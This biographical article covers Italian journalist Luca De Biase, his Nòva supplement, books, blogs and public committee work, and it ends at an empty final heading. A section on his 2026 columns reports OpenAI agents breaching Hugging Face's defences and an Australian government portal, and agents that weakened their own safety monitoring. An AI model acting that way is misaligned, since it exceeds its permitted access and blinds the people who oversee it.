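# Luca De Biase: the career of an Italian technology journalist

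## How did Luca De Biase become a technology journalist, and what did he build at Nòva?

Luca De Biase is an Italian journalist and author who writes about technology, innovation and the media. In 2005 he founded Nòva, the research, technology and innovation supplement of the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, and he headed it, with one interruption, into the early 2020s. He still writes for the paper as a columnist.

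Il Sole 24 Ore, based in Milan, is Italy's leading financial daily and belongs to Confindustria, the Italian employers' federation. According to Il Sole 24 ORE's *History*, the paper was formed in November 1965, when two business papers, Il Sole and 24 Ore, merged, and its first editorial was titled "Work Tool". Its readers use it to make business and professional decisions, so a supplement about research and innovation had to prove useful to them.

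De Biase often works in media ecology, the study of media as an environment that shapes how people think and act. Media ecologists focus on how a society's attention and public debate shift when its main means of communication change, more than on the content of any one article or broadcast. De Biase described the idea similarly to Martini in *Back to the Future of Media*, an interview on the website of his old university, Bocconi. He argued that people act on the information they have, and that the media both inform them about their surroundings and influence how they think. The Media Ecology Association gave him its James W. Carey Award for journalism in 2016.

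### Economics with history

De Biase took a degree in economic and social disciplines (DES, from its Italian initials) at Bocconi, a Milan university best known for economics and business. Martini introduces him as a historian by background, but De Biase describes the degree as solid economics combined with a historical view of large social and cultural changes. No source gives the year he graduated. He was 57 when Martini spoke to him, and had by then spent a year on a government committee for the digital agenda. Re-Imagine.eu's *Luca De Biase*, a profile from a Brussels organisation, places him on that committee in 2014 and 2015, so the interview dates from about 2015. If he started university at the usual age, he began in the late 1970s.

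He credits the degree with a habit he still applies as a reporter. New technologies appear all the time, but only a few change how people live and work, and it is hard to tell which ones will at launch. De Biase therefore considers each one over a long period, drawing on several disciplines, and asks what it changes and what stays the same.

De Biase's personal blog supports the favourable account of his course that he gave in an interview with his own university, Bocconi, where a graduate might be expected to praise it. In November 2006, some nine years before the interview, he had just posted De Biase (2006), *Secondo il Guardian il telefono Apple sta arrivando davvero*, and the blog's menu used headings from Fernand Braudel. Braudel was a French historian who looked past events to slower layers of history, such as everyday material life and structures that last for centuries. De Biase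 listed his own pages under "Vita quotidiana" (everyday life), fellow bloggers, nearly all Italian, under "Lunga durata" (long duration), and mostly foreign sites under "Annales", the name of the journal Braudel once edited. Listing bloggers under "long duration" was a joke that drew on Braudel's work.

The post, about a rumour of an Apple telephone, is an example of this habit. De Biase recalled that Steve Jobs had told him a couple of years earlier that mobile networks were too slow for such a device, and he judged that the time had now come. Apple announced the iPhone within seven weeks, though one correct prediction does not prove that the method works.

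### Newspapers and the first internet books

De Biase wrote for many other titles before and alongside Il Sole 24 Ore. The longest list comes from Edge, an American website on which scientists and writers answer an annual question. It includes the business daily Italia Oggi, the economic magazines Mondo Economico and Fortune Italy, the news weeklies Panorama and L'Espresso, two big general dailies, Corriere della Sera and La Stampa, and The Industry Standard, an American magazine about the internet business. Edge gives no dates or job titles, so it is unknown in what order he worked for them and whether he was on staff or freelance.

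The profiles don't give the date he joined Il Sole 24 Ore either. The newspaper's author page, *Luca De Biase*, describes him as a former *caporedattore* (senior desk editor) responsible for Nòva from 2005, the earliest year the newspaper gives for him. He may well have arrived earlier, since newspapers seldom give a new supplement to an outsider, but that is a guess. The earliest date in any of the profiles is 1994, when he won a prize called the Premio Sele d'Oro. Re-Imagine.eu lists the prize but doesn't give the reason for it.

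His early books are better evidence of what he was covering. Nexa, an internet research centre at the Politecnico di Torino that has him on its board of trustees, lists three of them without years:

- *In nome del popolo mondiale* ("In the name of the people of the world").
- *Il mago d'ebiz*, a pun on the Wizard of Oz and e-business.
- *Bidone.com?*, which he edited with the journalist Giorgio Meletti. *Bidone* is slang for a swindle or a dud, and the subtitle promises to show where Italy's net economy starts again from, so the book presumably followed the fall in internet shares that began in 2000.

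Dialoghi di Pistoia, a cultural festival in Tuscany, lists a fourth title, *Giornalisti online*, a manual of journalism for the internet age published by Yema in 2003. Titles alone are limited evidence, but these fit a reporter who had followed the commercial internet through its boom and crash, and who had turned to its effect on journalism two years before Nòva began.

### The Thursday supplement and its review

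Ferruccio de Bortoli became editor-in-chief of Il Sole 24 Ore in January 2005, and Nòva appeared the same year. The publisher's history of the company doesn't give the month of the launch or name a founder. De Biase is called the founder in profiles by organisations he works with, and he probably supplied the wording. Documents from the time confirm that he was in charge early on. For example, a press release of October 2006, preserved in Step1's *Nòva24 review* (2006) on the site of a Catania online magazine, names him as *responsabile*, or head, of Nòva24, the supplement's other name.

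Nòva came out on Thursdays as a tabloid inside a broadsheet newspaper. According to the release, its purpose was to look for new sources of innovation in scientific work and technology products. *Nova, Italy's engaging innovation supplement*, a short post by the design consultancy Experientia, provides a rare outside view. The post marked the hundredth weekly edition, about two years after the launch. It named De Biase as the supplement's leader and picked out two items for readers of English, both unusual for a financial daily. One was an interview with Boris de Ruyter, a Philips Research scientist who used the company's Home Lab to test how people use interactive systems. The other was video of a lecture by the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling.

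The supplement still served the paper's core readers. On 22 November 2006 it took part in a conference on innovation and design with Borsa Italiana, which runs the Milan stock exchange, the design school Domus Academy and others. De Biase noted on his blog that a speaker from the exchange had shown exceptional stock-market results for listed companies that concentrated on design, which gave investors a reason to value creativity.

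A month earlier, on 5 October 2006, the newspaper had launched Nòva24 Review, a 128-page magazine sold in newsstands and bookshops every two months for 6 euros. De Bortoli was its director and De Biase its curator. Each issue was to contain three original essays and a selection of articles from the weekly, under the headings Steps, Glances, Voices, Thoughts and Dreams. The publisher was aiming at readers who wanted to read about the same subjects more calmly and attentively.

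The first issue included an essay by Francesca Pasinelli, scientific director of the medical charity Telethon, on how 25,000 Italian companies had come to invest in basic research. Giuseppe Caravita, a correspondent for Nòva24, wrote about net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all internet traffic alike, and how the internet's open structure helps new ventures start. Andrea Granelli of Domus Academy wrote about beauty and art as keys to economic development. Granelli also spoke at the November conference, and De Biase put the slides on his blog. A small circle of contributors evidently moved between the weekly, the review, the events and the blogs.

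An Edge note from late 2011 or later describes the Review as no longer published. No source gives the date of its last issue, its sales figures or the reason it closed.

### Nòva100 and his own two blogs

Nòva also published writers from outside the newsroom. Nòva100 is the newspaper's platform of independent blogs, and Edge credits De Biase as its promoter. None of his profiles gives its launch date. At the time of the hundredth edition, Experientia mentioned a blog by Fabio Turel on the Nòva site, so the supplement was hosting outside bloggers by about 2007.

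De Biase's publisher also invested in blogs. In June 2007, Il Sole 24 ORE (2007) announced that it had bought 30% of Blogosfere, a company founded in October 2005. Blogosfere published more than 150 professional blogs, each run by an expert in its subject, and had over a million unique users. Whether De Biase had any part in the purchase is unknown.

In November 2006, De Biase told Bocconi students that a group of blogs works when it gathers posts by different people on a common topic, but goes wrong when all its links point inward and create a closed world. He added that newspapers might survive if they accepted that they "are not their paper". Nòva100 seems to apply both ideas, though De Biase does not make the connection himself.

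De Biase keeps two blogs, which are easy to confuse. The older one appears to be his personal blog, at blog.debiase.com. No source gives its starting date, but it was running by November 2006 and already had a podcast, a video section and a long list of fellow bloggers, so he had probably kept it for some time. It carried his copyright line and an English subtitle that described Italy as "a laboratory for the study of broken democracy and creative capitalism". One week's posts ranged from neuroscience to a novel set in Mumbai.

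Crossroads, the second blog, is on Nòva100, which is part of the newspaper's website, and follows the newspaper's rules for readers' comments. It existed by about the end of 2009, when the news site Blitz Quotidiano quoted from it on Rupert Murdoch's plan to pull his papers from Google News. On its "about" page, *Chi sono*, De Biase says he is looking for ideas that shift the limits of the possible, and for the facts, people and communities a little beyond those limits. The page also links to his personal blog. New posts were still appearing on Crossroads in June 2026.

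### La Vita Nòva

The last of the formats was La Vita Nòva, a tablet magazine app published every two months, whose name echoes Dante's *Vita nova*. It soon won prizes. Edge lists the Prix Möbius in Lugano and a Lovie Award in London, both in 2011, and Re-Imagine.eu has a longer list that includes M20, Spd and Apple's iTunes Rewind 2011. Of these, only the Prix Möbius has a dated notice from the publisher, 24 ORE Group (3 October 2011).

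De Biase later made a case for reading on tablets that helps explain why a newspaper would try a tablet magazine. He cited research by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, which found that visitors stay on a newspaper's homepage for 70 seconds on average, while a newspaper on a tablet stays open for 15 minutes. He argued that a single news item on the web has no value, that readers pay for the context and presentation that help them judge what is new and how much it matters, and that tablet readers stay long enough for a publisher to provide these. He said this about 2015, without mentioning La Vita Nòva, so it may be hindsight. The prizes reflect the opinion of juries, and no circulation figures are available to show whether readers agreed. No source gives the date the magazine closed, but Re-Imagine.eu still listed him as its chief editor in a profile from 2016 or later.

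### The change of June 2011

By the time the Möbius prize came, De Biase no longer headed the weekly supplement. On 18 June 2011 the publisher, Il Sole 24 ORE (2011), announced that Nòva24 would move the next day from Thursday to Sunday and from tabloid to broadsheet, under a new editor-in-chief, Fernanda Roggero. The Italian release calls Roggero the new *responsabile*, the same word the 2006 release used for De Biase, so she was almost certainly taking over his job. The announcement does not mention De Biase, and most of his profiles omit the episode.

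The publisher also promised that Nòva would help companies understand new technology and use it to compete, and that its product pages would offer consumers previews, tests and comparisons. In the release, it called this "an extremely practical approach". This was a clear shift in emphasis from the essays on beauty and the section called Dreams, and was closer to the "Work Tool" of 1965.

No source explains why the head of Nòva changed, but the change seems to have been part of a general overhaul. Roberto Napoletano had become the newspaper's editor-in-chief in March 2011, and its culture supplement, Domenica, got a new head and a new format on the same day as Nòva. Blitz Quotidiano reported that Domenica's new head was Armando Massarenti, a writer on philosophy and science. An overhaul would explain the June timing, but it is unclear whether De Biase was pushed out or chose to leave. He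 had other work, including the Ahref Foundation, a research centre on the quality of information in digital media, which he had chaired since 2010.

He stayed with the company. After the autumn prizes, Edge described him as "currently editor at Nova 24" and as managing La Vita Nòva. The first phrase is too vague to date his return, since it could mean that he was back in charge, that he was one editor among several, or that nobody had updated the note.

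### Return and final handover

The newspaper kept Nòva24 as its brand for technology news when it relaunched its website in January 2013, according to VareseNews' *Il nuovo Sole24ore.com, la bellezza della carta e la forza del web* (2013). Nòva was still a Sunday insert that September. Sarzana (2013), in *E' l'ora x per la storia dell'internet italiana. Controriformatori in rete*, pointed readers to that day's front page, on net neutrality and on measures that Italy's communications regulator was preparing for the internet. Nòva was therefore still covering policy as well as giving practical advice. Neither source names the head of the supplement.

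De Biase was editor-in-chief of Nòva again by about 2015, when Martini introduced him by that title in an interview. He therefore returned between the summer of 2011 and that interview, but no source gives a more precise date or the length of Roggero's tenure.

He then stayed for at least five years. Around 2020, *Luca De Biase*, from the European Parliament's science and media service (ESMH), still described him as head of the section. Nòva had a Thursday page again by 15 April 2021, when page 23 of Il Sole 24 Ore (2021) carried the Nòva 24 label. It is unclear when Nòva stopped appearing on Sundays.

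The final handover took place between early 2021 and early 2023, if a note from Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated, was accurate when it went online. Imminent's *Luca De Biase* describes him as head of the innovation section, and must be later than January 2021 because it refers to a post he held until then. By 25 February 2023, when his biography on the newspaper's author page was last updated, he was a columnist and a former *caporedattore*. *Luca De Biase*, from the Trieste graduate school SISSA, lists a book of 2022 and also describes him as a columnist who founded Nòva. None of these organisations names a successor or gives a reason for the change. The newspaper's biography dates his responsibility for Nòva "from 2005", but gives no closing year and doesn't mention Roggero.

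## What do his books and his writing on AI argue?

De Biase kept writing books while he ran Nòva and afterwards. *Economia della felicità* ("Economics of happiness", 2007) ranges from the blogosphere to the value of gifts, according to its subtitle. *Cambiare pagina* ("Turning the page", 2011) is about how to survive the "media of loneliness", and *I media civici* ("Civic media") followed in 2012. The later books move from the media to people and their work. *Homo pluralis* (2015) is about being human in a technological age, and *Il lavoro del futuro* ("The work of the future", 2018) is the only book named in Il Sole 24 Ore's biography of him. The title of *Eppur s'innova* (2022) plays on the words attributed to Galileo, "and yet it moves". He also wrote *Come saremo* (2016) with the philosopher of science Telmo Pievani and *Innovazione armonica* (2020) with Francesco Cicione.

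His interviews and essays from the same years are a better guide to his reasoning than these titles and subtitles, which give only his subjects.

### From scarce space to scarce attention

De Biase has made the same argument about journalism for about ten years. When newspapers existed only on paper, column space was scarce and publishers controlled it. Online there is room for everything, but readers' time is scarce. He told Martini this in about 2015 and concluded that power was passing from publishers to the public. He repeated the argument in almost the same terms to Cavalcoli in *The Future of Journalism in an Age of Social Media*, another article on Bocconi's website. That article probably dates from 2025, since it gives podcast figures for the end of 2024.

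The change also affects what a newspaper sells. An advertiser in a printed paper pays for space on a page, regardless of who looks at it. On a screen, the advertiser pays for some of one person's time, which the publisher can measure in page views and minutes. De Biase told Martini that advertisers find this time a much more interesting resource, and that publishers must be able to charge for it. He was probably too hopeful, because social platforms also sell people's time, have far more of it and measure it at least as closely. In the later article, Cavalcoli wrote that newspapers had not won the competition with these platforms.

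De Biase wants publishers to be engaging, but he thinks the job of journalism is to check statements about the world, which he treats as hypotheses, against facts gathered by "a shared method". He doesn't claim that journalists can be totally objective. He told Martini that opinions will always divide people, and rightly so, but that people have facts in common and need an agreed way of establishing them. He told Cavalcoli that the method consists of verifying sources, staying independent and being accurate, and that the result can be fairly light and even fun.

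He argues that platforms such as X and Instagram exist to entertain, so journalists need another space where readers come to find things out. He gave two examples. Il Post, an Italian online newspaper, has built a community of readers and keeps telling them how carefully it works. ProPublica, an American organisation, carries out investigations that newspapers no longer do and won a Pulitzer Prize three years after its founding. These are good examples of the journalism he wants, but weaker evidence that readers will pay for it, since ProPublica depends largely on donations.

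Riccardo Haupt, another Bocconi graduate in the same article, runs the podcast company Chora&Will Media, which tries to build a community around its programmes. Haupt said that journalism as news of what happened yesterday is dead, because everyone already has it on a phone. In Haupt's view, the strongest brands are people whose faces and voices the audience knows, whereas De Biase wants readers to be loyal to a way of working. The spread of fake images helps De Biase's case. Francesco Carione, general manager of the sports daily Gazzetta dello Sport, told Cavalcoli that fakes will make readers rely more on those who do the "dirty verification work".

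### Ideologies, theories and exponential curves

De Biase has asked for the same discipline in writing about innovation. In about 2018 he discussed open innovation with Todesco in *De Biase*, an interview for the same university. Open innovation, which Henry Chesbrough of Berkeley had developed about fifteen years earlier, is the idea that companies and researchers do better by exchanging ideas across organisations than by keeping them to themselves. The makers' movement came later, and its followers believed that sharing designs and 3D-printing objects could change how the economy works. De Biase called this an ideological construction. Its supporters had assumed that craft and manufacturing could repeat what open-source programmers had done with software, and it was by then clear that things were "not exactly like that".

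He kept the idea of open innovation, but now regarded it as a theory that people can test and adapt as evidence comes in. He still saw value in places where people from different fields meet by chance, such as co-working centres and Fab Labs, workshops that started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He also described a rival theory, that firms should keep their secrets and their ownership of inventions to protect profits, and he expected opinion to swing between the two. This was a useful admission, from the head of an innovation supplement, that open innovation had been promoted more than its results justified.

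Five years later he applied a similar test to digital growth in his essay *Curve esponenziali* ("Exponential curves"). It appeared in *Il fattore umano* (2023), an issue of Civiltà delle Macchine, a magazine on technology and culture. The essay draws on *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report in which a team at MIT modelled population, industry, food, resources and pollution together. De Biase contrasts the team's model with the linear models economists were used to. In a linear model, a bigger harvest lowers food prices, and consumers spend the savings on something else. In the MIT model, a bigger harvest also feeds a larger population, which supports more industry. That industry pollutes more and uses up resources, which may eventually ruin the harvest.

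Growth of this kind starts out exponential, then levels off in an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. In the standard equation, a quantity N grows at the rate rN(1 − N/K), where r is the initial growth rate and K is the limit that the surroundings impose. While N is small, 1 − N/K is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, 1 − N/K approaches zero and growth stops. Early figures fit an exponential curve and a logistic curve about equally well, so an investor who looks only at a technology's first years can't tell where the limit is.

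De Biase thinks that digital culture forgot about K. Its confidence came from Moore's law, that the processing power available at a given cost doubles every 18 to 24 months, and from Metcalfe's law, that a network's value grows faster than its number of users. (The value is usually said to grow with the square of the number of users, which is fast but not exponential.) Believers in the "singularity" extended Moore's curve to a point where computers would surpass all of humanity in intelligence and people would have to merge with their machines. De Biase calls this a science-fiction story presented as inescapable. People paid $10,000 a week to study it at Singularity University, and financiers kept putting money into "scalable" technologies, which could grow exponentially.

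He doesn't agree with those who predict collapse either. He grants that new technology has repeatedly pushed back the limits to growth, which seemed to refute the view, dating back to Malthus, that exponential growth must eventually stop. But he also points to the climate emergency, the psychological risks of social networks and the energy consumption of large AI models. He concludes that neither catastrophe nor triumph is inevitable, and that engineers should design "sociotechnical" systems, which take account from the start of how people will behave once the technology is in use. The conclusion is sensible but general, and he gives no example of such a system at the end of the essay.

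### The columns of 2026 and the OpenAI case

By 2026 AI was his main subject. In February, when Elon Musk's SpaceX merged with the AI company xAI, he asked what lay behind its valuation of 1,250 billion, under a headline that described the "Musk economy" as one science-fiction story and two doses of business. In June he wrote in the newspaper that even marvellous technologies do not change a company until people use them to change a process or make something new, which is close to what he had said about open innovation. In July he observed that people who want to calm fears about automation almost always use medicine as their example, and in another column he warned that the gigantic scale of data centres puts the system at risk.

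On 16 June 2026 De Biase published a post on Crossroads about transparency in the use of AI and in its regulation. He returned to the subject in July, after a test in which an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, got through the defences of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a column of 22 July he objected to OpenAI's word for this, "incident", because the company had designed the agent to overcome defences of that kind. The next day De Biase (2026), in *L’uso dell’AI nella guerra alla realtà*, called the episode the latest in a series that he named the "anthropomorphisation of AI", and said that the account of it was opaque and useful mainly to Big Tech.

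His view is understandable, because a story about a program that escapes makes the program the main character, and readers may forget the people who built it, set up the test and were responsible for its boundaries. Such a story also advertises how capable the product is. But his objection to OpenAI's use of the word "incident" is only half right. The agent was built to break through defences, so it was doing its job when it did, but reaching a real company's systems was still a failure.

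Later disclosures support his complaint about openness. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one June case, an agent breached an Australian government data portal. The government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

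The same disclosures make it harder to treat the July episode as mainly a matter of storytelling. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), reported two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. We can see a pattern in what these programs did without crediting them with human motives, and "designed to attack" does not explain the behavior of agents that were following routine instructions. It is also unclear whether such stories mainly help the companies, since the Australian case led a government to plan tighter rules. De Biase was right to ask who was telling the story and what they had left out, but the events were more serious than his July post suggested.

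### *Fondazione* and the artificial civilisation

De Biase's fullest statement on AI is *Fondazione. I principi della civiltà artificiale* ("Foundation. The principles of artificial civilisation"), which Apogeo published in September 2026. He introduced the book in three short podcasts. In *È pronto*, his 15 September post announcing the book, De Biase (2026) called it the story of "a civilisation that does not yet exist, but already dominates the world".

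He uses the word civilisation because he thinks a society is organising itself around a technology of knowledge that will in time concern everyone and every part of life. A machine that only made one industry more productive would not qualify. *L'intelligenza artificiale come progetto di civiltà* (Kettmaier, 2026), published on Nòva100 eight days after the announcement, makes the historical comparison behind this idea clearer. It compares AI with writing, the clock and the printing press. Writing let memory outlive the people who held it, clocks let people coordinate their work, and print created a public of strangers who read the same pages. Each changed what people could know, who could know it and on what terms. Kettmaier doesn't mention De Biase's book, but the two men think along similar lines.

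The difficulty with this first step is that De Biase's forecast, that AI will concern everyone "in prospect", is much the same as the one the heads of AI companies make when they raise money. He distrusts their story of the future, but his idea of a new civilisation depends on part of it being true.

The rest of his opening line seems contradictory, but he resolves this by separating the civilisation from the story about it. He argues that the civilisation does not yet exist because it is still forming inside an older one, which runs on the logic of financial capitalism. It already dominates because the powerful "technocapitalists" who want to build it keep imposing their account of the future on Western debate, and people base many decisions today on that account.

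His earlier essay helps to show how a story could have this effect. Company leaders describe a future as certain, and investors who believe them pay for data centres and models. Governments and other firms then plan around these investments, which makes the predicted future look more certain. De Biase described the first part of this process in 2023, when he wrote about the money that followed the idea of endless exponential growth. In the 2026 post, he also writes that the AI companies have borrowed and spent so heavily that he is reminded of the phrase "too big to fail", from the banking crisis of 2007–2008. He notes that many people think a comparable crash is possible.

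Another explanation is that AI attracts money because the systems work, and that the leaders' stories follow the results. De Biase allows for this, writing that nobody is playing down the importance of these technologies and that, if anything, people underestimate the innovations that could come from using them thoughtfully. But he does not try to separate the effect of the stories from that of the results, which would be hard to do while both are growing together.

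He also wrote in the announcement that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk were "in these days" coming to an agreement to slow the development of frontier models, the most advanced ones. He gives no source, and his wording describes talks still under way. OpenAI did stop training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had done so because a research model had gained limited internet access. Any agreement the three reached did not stop OpenAI from releasing a new flagship model in November, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world.

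His larger argument doesn't depend on this claim. He says that what the technocapitalists do is essential for understanding how the artificial civilisation begins, but not necessarily how it develops in the long run. He credits this long view to his studies at Bocconi.

### Possibilism

De Biase thinks the future will probably not be the one the most powerful people imagine, though he is certain that human imagination will influence it. He suggests that people might find some support in AI for tackling enormous problems, including climate change, social polarisation, security and a change of direction in population trends. It might also support them in the need to reform education and plan for the health of every living species.

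He insists that looking for such alternatives "is not optimism but possibilism". A possibilist, in his sense, claims only that the future the powerful present as settled is one of several still possible, whereas an optimist expects things to turn out well. So people have a reason to look for other outcomes even if they think a bad one is more likely. The idea builds on his 2023 conclusion that neither catastrophe nor triumph is inevitable.

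The French historian Lucien Febvre, who co-founded the journal Annales, used the word for the view that geography offers people possibilities from which they choose. De Biase draws heavily on Braudel, another French historian, so he may have had Febvre in mind, but that is a guess.

Possibilism is not yet a theory by the standard De Biase set in 2018. Almost any future is compatible with the claim that alternatives existed, so evidence can hardly count against it. To make it testable, he would have to say which decisions are still open, who could make them and how long they have. The loans and building sites that worry him suggest that some choices are already expensive to reverse. He acknowledges in the announcement that the argument needs developing.

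### A review from a fellow blogger

The first notice of the book, Kettmaier (2026), *Perché ci sono libri importanti da leggere?*, was posted on 15 October. It called the book important for capturing in the present something of the future people are already building. Kettmaier singled out the argument that stories about a future that does not exist can steer decisions now, until people see the results of human choices as inevitable. The post is only a few paragraphs long, contains no criticism, and promises a fuller account within days.

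Kettmaier is not an independent judge. He blogs on Nòva100, the platform that De Biase promoted, and two months earlier De Biase had praised a book of his. In *Kettmajer. La delega tecnologica assoluta e il futuro dell’intelligenza*, De Biase (2026) reviewed *La coscienza delegata* ("Delegated conscience") by Michele Kettmajer, who applies Christian thought to technology, and admired the author's "generous breadth of views". De Biase spells the surname differently but links to Kettmaier's blog as the author's own, so they are the same man. Kettmaier's review may be sincere, and it shows that a like-minded reader found the argument persuasive, but no independent review has turned up.

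## What public, research and teaching roles has he held, and what does he do now?

Besides his journalism and books, De Biase has spent some fifteen years serving on government committees, working in research centres and lecturing. Most of these posts were advisory. He told a Senate hearing in 2021 that he was, in the end, "a journalist who studies a lot".

### The Ahref Foundation and its platform

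De Biase chaired the research centre Ahref from its start in 2010 until April 2014. According to VareseNews' *Qualità dell'informazione, questo è il problema* (2016), he continued its work on civic media afterwards. He co-founded the association MediaCivici, and Nexa lists him as president of its scientific committee.

The foundation's best-documented product is Civici, an online platform for public consultations. The Bruno Kessler Foundation, a research institute in Trento, paid for the research behind it. The Italian government used Civici free of charge for a consultation on constitutional reform, and in July 2014 a Chamber of Deputies staff member wrote that the Chamber was using it too.

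Fiorella De Cindio of the University of Milan objected in *"INTERNET BILL OF RIGHTS", AL VIA COMMISSIONE* (2014), a discussion on Nexa's mailing list. She asked why public bodies kept choosing proprietary software, which raises the question of who owns citizens' data. She recalled that De Biase had asked at a Nexa conference a year earlier how to make Civici open source, and that the session chair had told him many licences were available for that.

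Someone replying for the foundation wrote that the public bodies had access to all the data and that the consultation had been a useful test of the platform. The licence was taking time because Ahref's statute required it to spend its money on civic discussion, whereas ordinary open-source licences let people use software for any purpose. De Cindio's question was still fair, since outsiders can't check how a closed platform handles a consultation. No source shows whether the promised licence appeared.

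### Startups and the digital agenda

In 2012 De Biase joined a task force at the Ministry of Economic Development to prepare a law that would help innovative startups form, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. That October the government issued a decree that gave these companies their own legal status, with tax incentives and lighter rules. De Biase's proposals are unknown. He also co-founded ItaliaStartup, an association for the sector. According to Re-Imagine Europa, he served on startup commissions for the Lazio region and for Assolombarda, the employers' association of the Milan area.

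De Biase began working on the digital agenda in 2013, when he joined a unit that advised the prime minister. The agenda was Italy's plan to bring its networks, public services and skills up to European targets. He then sat on the permanent committee for innovation and the digital agenda in 2014 and 2015, and on a scientific committee for Emilia-Romagna's regional agenda.

He told Martini that Italy was behind in every area the European Union had listed. The government planned to start with three projects: a new electronic identity card, a national civil registry and electronic invoicing. His own priority was digital literacy. About ten million people attend Italian schools each year, he said, yet the country's functional illiteracy was closer to Mexico's than to Germany's. He thought this kept people from using digital tools and, worse, from imagining what they could do with them.

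This was a harder problem than the government's three projects because a ministry can't improve adults' reading comprehension by decree, the way it can introduce a new identity card. Progress was slow. About six years later, the working group on online hate that De Biase coordinated noted that Italy ranked last for human capital in the European Commission's digital index, both in basic skills and in the number of specialists.

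### The Declaration of Internet Rights

In July 2014 Laura Boldrini, president of the Chamber of Deputies, set up a study commission to draft principles for the internet. The jurist Stefano Rodotà chaired it (Razzante, 2015, *Internet ha i suoi diritti. Mancano ancora i doveri*). De Biase sat on it with deputies, scholars, people from the industry and representatives of associations. Fiorello Cortiana, a former senator, argued on the Nexa list that Boldrini should have invited open applications. Juan Carlos De Martin of Nexa replied that a study commission was neither a public tender nor an election, and that people should judge it by its work.

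The commission published a draft in October 2014 and opened it to comment for five months. According to WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, the consultation drew 14,000 visits and 590 opinions. The commission approved the final text, Camera dei deputati's *Dichiarazione dei diritti in Internet* (2015), on 28 July 2015.

Its fourteen articles make internet access a fundamental right and require public institutions to remove economic and social obstacles to it. They also call for schools to teach people to use the internet with understanding. The article on net neutrality bans discrimination between data based on sender, recipient, content or device.

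Several articles deal with the imbalance between individuals and large organisations:

- Consent does not justify processing a person's data if the organisation asking for it has significantly more power than that person.
- Nobody may take a decision with serious effects on people solely on the basis of automated profiling.
- People may use technical tools to stay anonymous, but a judge can order their identification in cases such as an attack on someone's dignity.
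- People can have search engines drop links to information about them that no longer matters to the public, and anyone may challenge the removal in court.
- Platforms that have become essential services must make their main functions and data work with those of other platforms.

Pollicino and Bassini, two legal scholars writing on a London School of Economics blog the following week, called the Declaration an exclusively political document and explained that a statute can contradict it and remain valid. They also complained that it contains no clear and direct reference to freedom of expression. This criticism is a little harsh, because Article 13 rules out limits on the expression of thought, though it does so under the heading of security. The article's next sentence promises protection from incitement to hatred, with no guidance for cases where the two conflict. Renata Avila of the World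 Wide Web Foundation welcomed the article on access but found the protection of anonymity and encryption too weak.

In September 2015 the presidents of the Italian and French lower houses signed a joint declaration in Paris (Allegri, 2016) describing the internet as a common good of the whole world. In a motion, the deputy Stefano Quintarelli asked the Italian government to promote the Declaration's principles at home and abroad. The Declaration's articles on education match what De Biase was telling interviewers at the time, but no source connects him with any particular clause.

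### The working group on online hate

De Biase chaired the government's working group on online hate, which the minister for technological innovation set up with the justice ministry and the prime minister's publishing department. He was already chairing it around 2020, according to the European Parliament's ESMH, and continued until January 2021, according to Imminent.

The group's official report, Gruppo di lavoro Odio online's *Rapporto finale* (2021), lists its 25 members alphabetically and names no chair. Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico n. 32* (2021), the transcript of a hearing that December, independently confirms De Biase's role, introducing him as the group's coordinator.

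The members began from the position that people are free to feel hatred and that responsibility starts when they act on it. They declined to write a standard definition of hate speech and left the judgement to the courts. They also advised against new criminal offences because Italian law already covers threats, harassment, defamation and incitement. The only gap they thought worth examining was doxing, the publication of someone's personal details to harm them.

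In the long term, they wanted a national programme of digital education, perhaps with an hour of digital citizenship a week in every school, starting with the youngest children. Existing civics lessons left about eleven hours a year for the subject. Journalists would have to take training on hate speech, and newspapers that ran campaigns of incitement would lose public money.

The group wanted platforms to be free to remove harmful posts without becoming liable for everything their users write. In return, platforms would have to publish clear rules, explain how their algorithms recommend content, give researchers access to key data, and offer users whose posts they delete a quick appeal to an independent body made up of humans. The European Commission had already proposed much of this in its Digital Services Act in December 2020, as the members acknowledged, so the group deserves little credit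 for the law the EU adopted in 2022.

The last set of recommendations, on "infodiversity", sounds the most like De Biase. Platforms funded by advertising can sell any kind of attention, including the attention that abuse attracts, and the group compared their dominance to a monoculture that pollutes its surroundings. It proposed helping platforms with other business models grow through funding, stricter antitrust rules and a requirement that services work together. Schools, museums and libraries could start some of these platforms.

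De Biase expanded on this idea when he spoke to the senators. He said that dealing with hateful posts one at a time was like stopping a collapsing dam with a finger, and that it made more sense to study the system that encourages them. He asked for independent scientists to examine the platforms from the inside, and for the antitrust, communications and privacy authorities to work together. He also recalled that Giovanni Buttarelli, a European data protection official, had agreed with him that the right to move one's data to a competing platform was more of a suggestion than a rule as long as there was no common format and no competitor.

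One of De Biase's statistics was misleading because it compared two percentages that measure different things. He said that Facebook deleted 26 million hateful messages a quarter and reported this as 97% of the total, while the share in its internal studies was 5%. The 97% was the share of deleted messages that Facebook's systems had found before a user complained, and the 5% was an estimate of the share of all hate speech that it removed. The low figure supports his argument about the dam, but the contrast does not show that Facebook had lied about the total. Francesco Verducci, who was presiding, took the contrast as a sign that the platforms' data were unreliable.

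De Biase's favourite example of a healthy platform, WikiTribune, is also weaker than he suggested. He said people behave well there because they copy those around them, but the site was small and may have attracted people who were already polite.

The group finished its report on 5 February 2021, days before the government that had commissioned it left office. No source shows that the next government acted on the recommendations. The Senate commission did use his evidence, and the Senate later cited his description of a gigantic wave of hate speech.

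### Climate-neutral cities

De Biase also belonged to the European Commission's Mission Assembly for Climate-Neutral and Smart Cities. The mission aims to make 100 European cities climate-neutral by 2030, and the assembly's experts supplied ideas to the smaller board that drew up the plan. The notes that mention his membership date from around 2020 and 2021 and don't include his start and end dates or anything he proposed.

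### Teaching and awards

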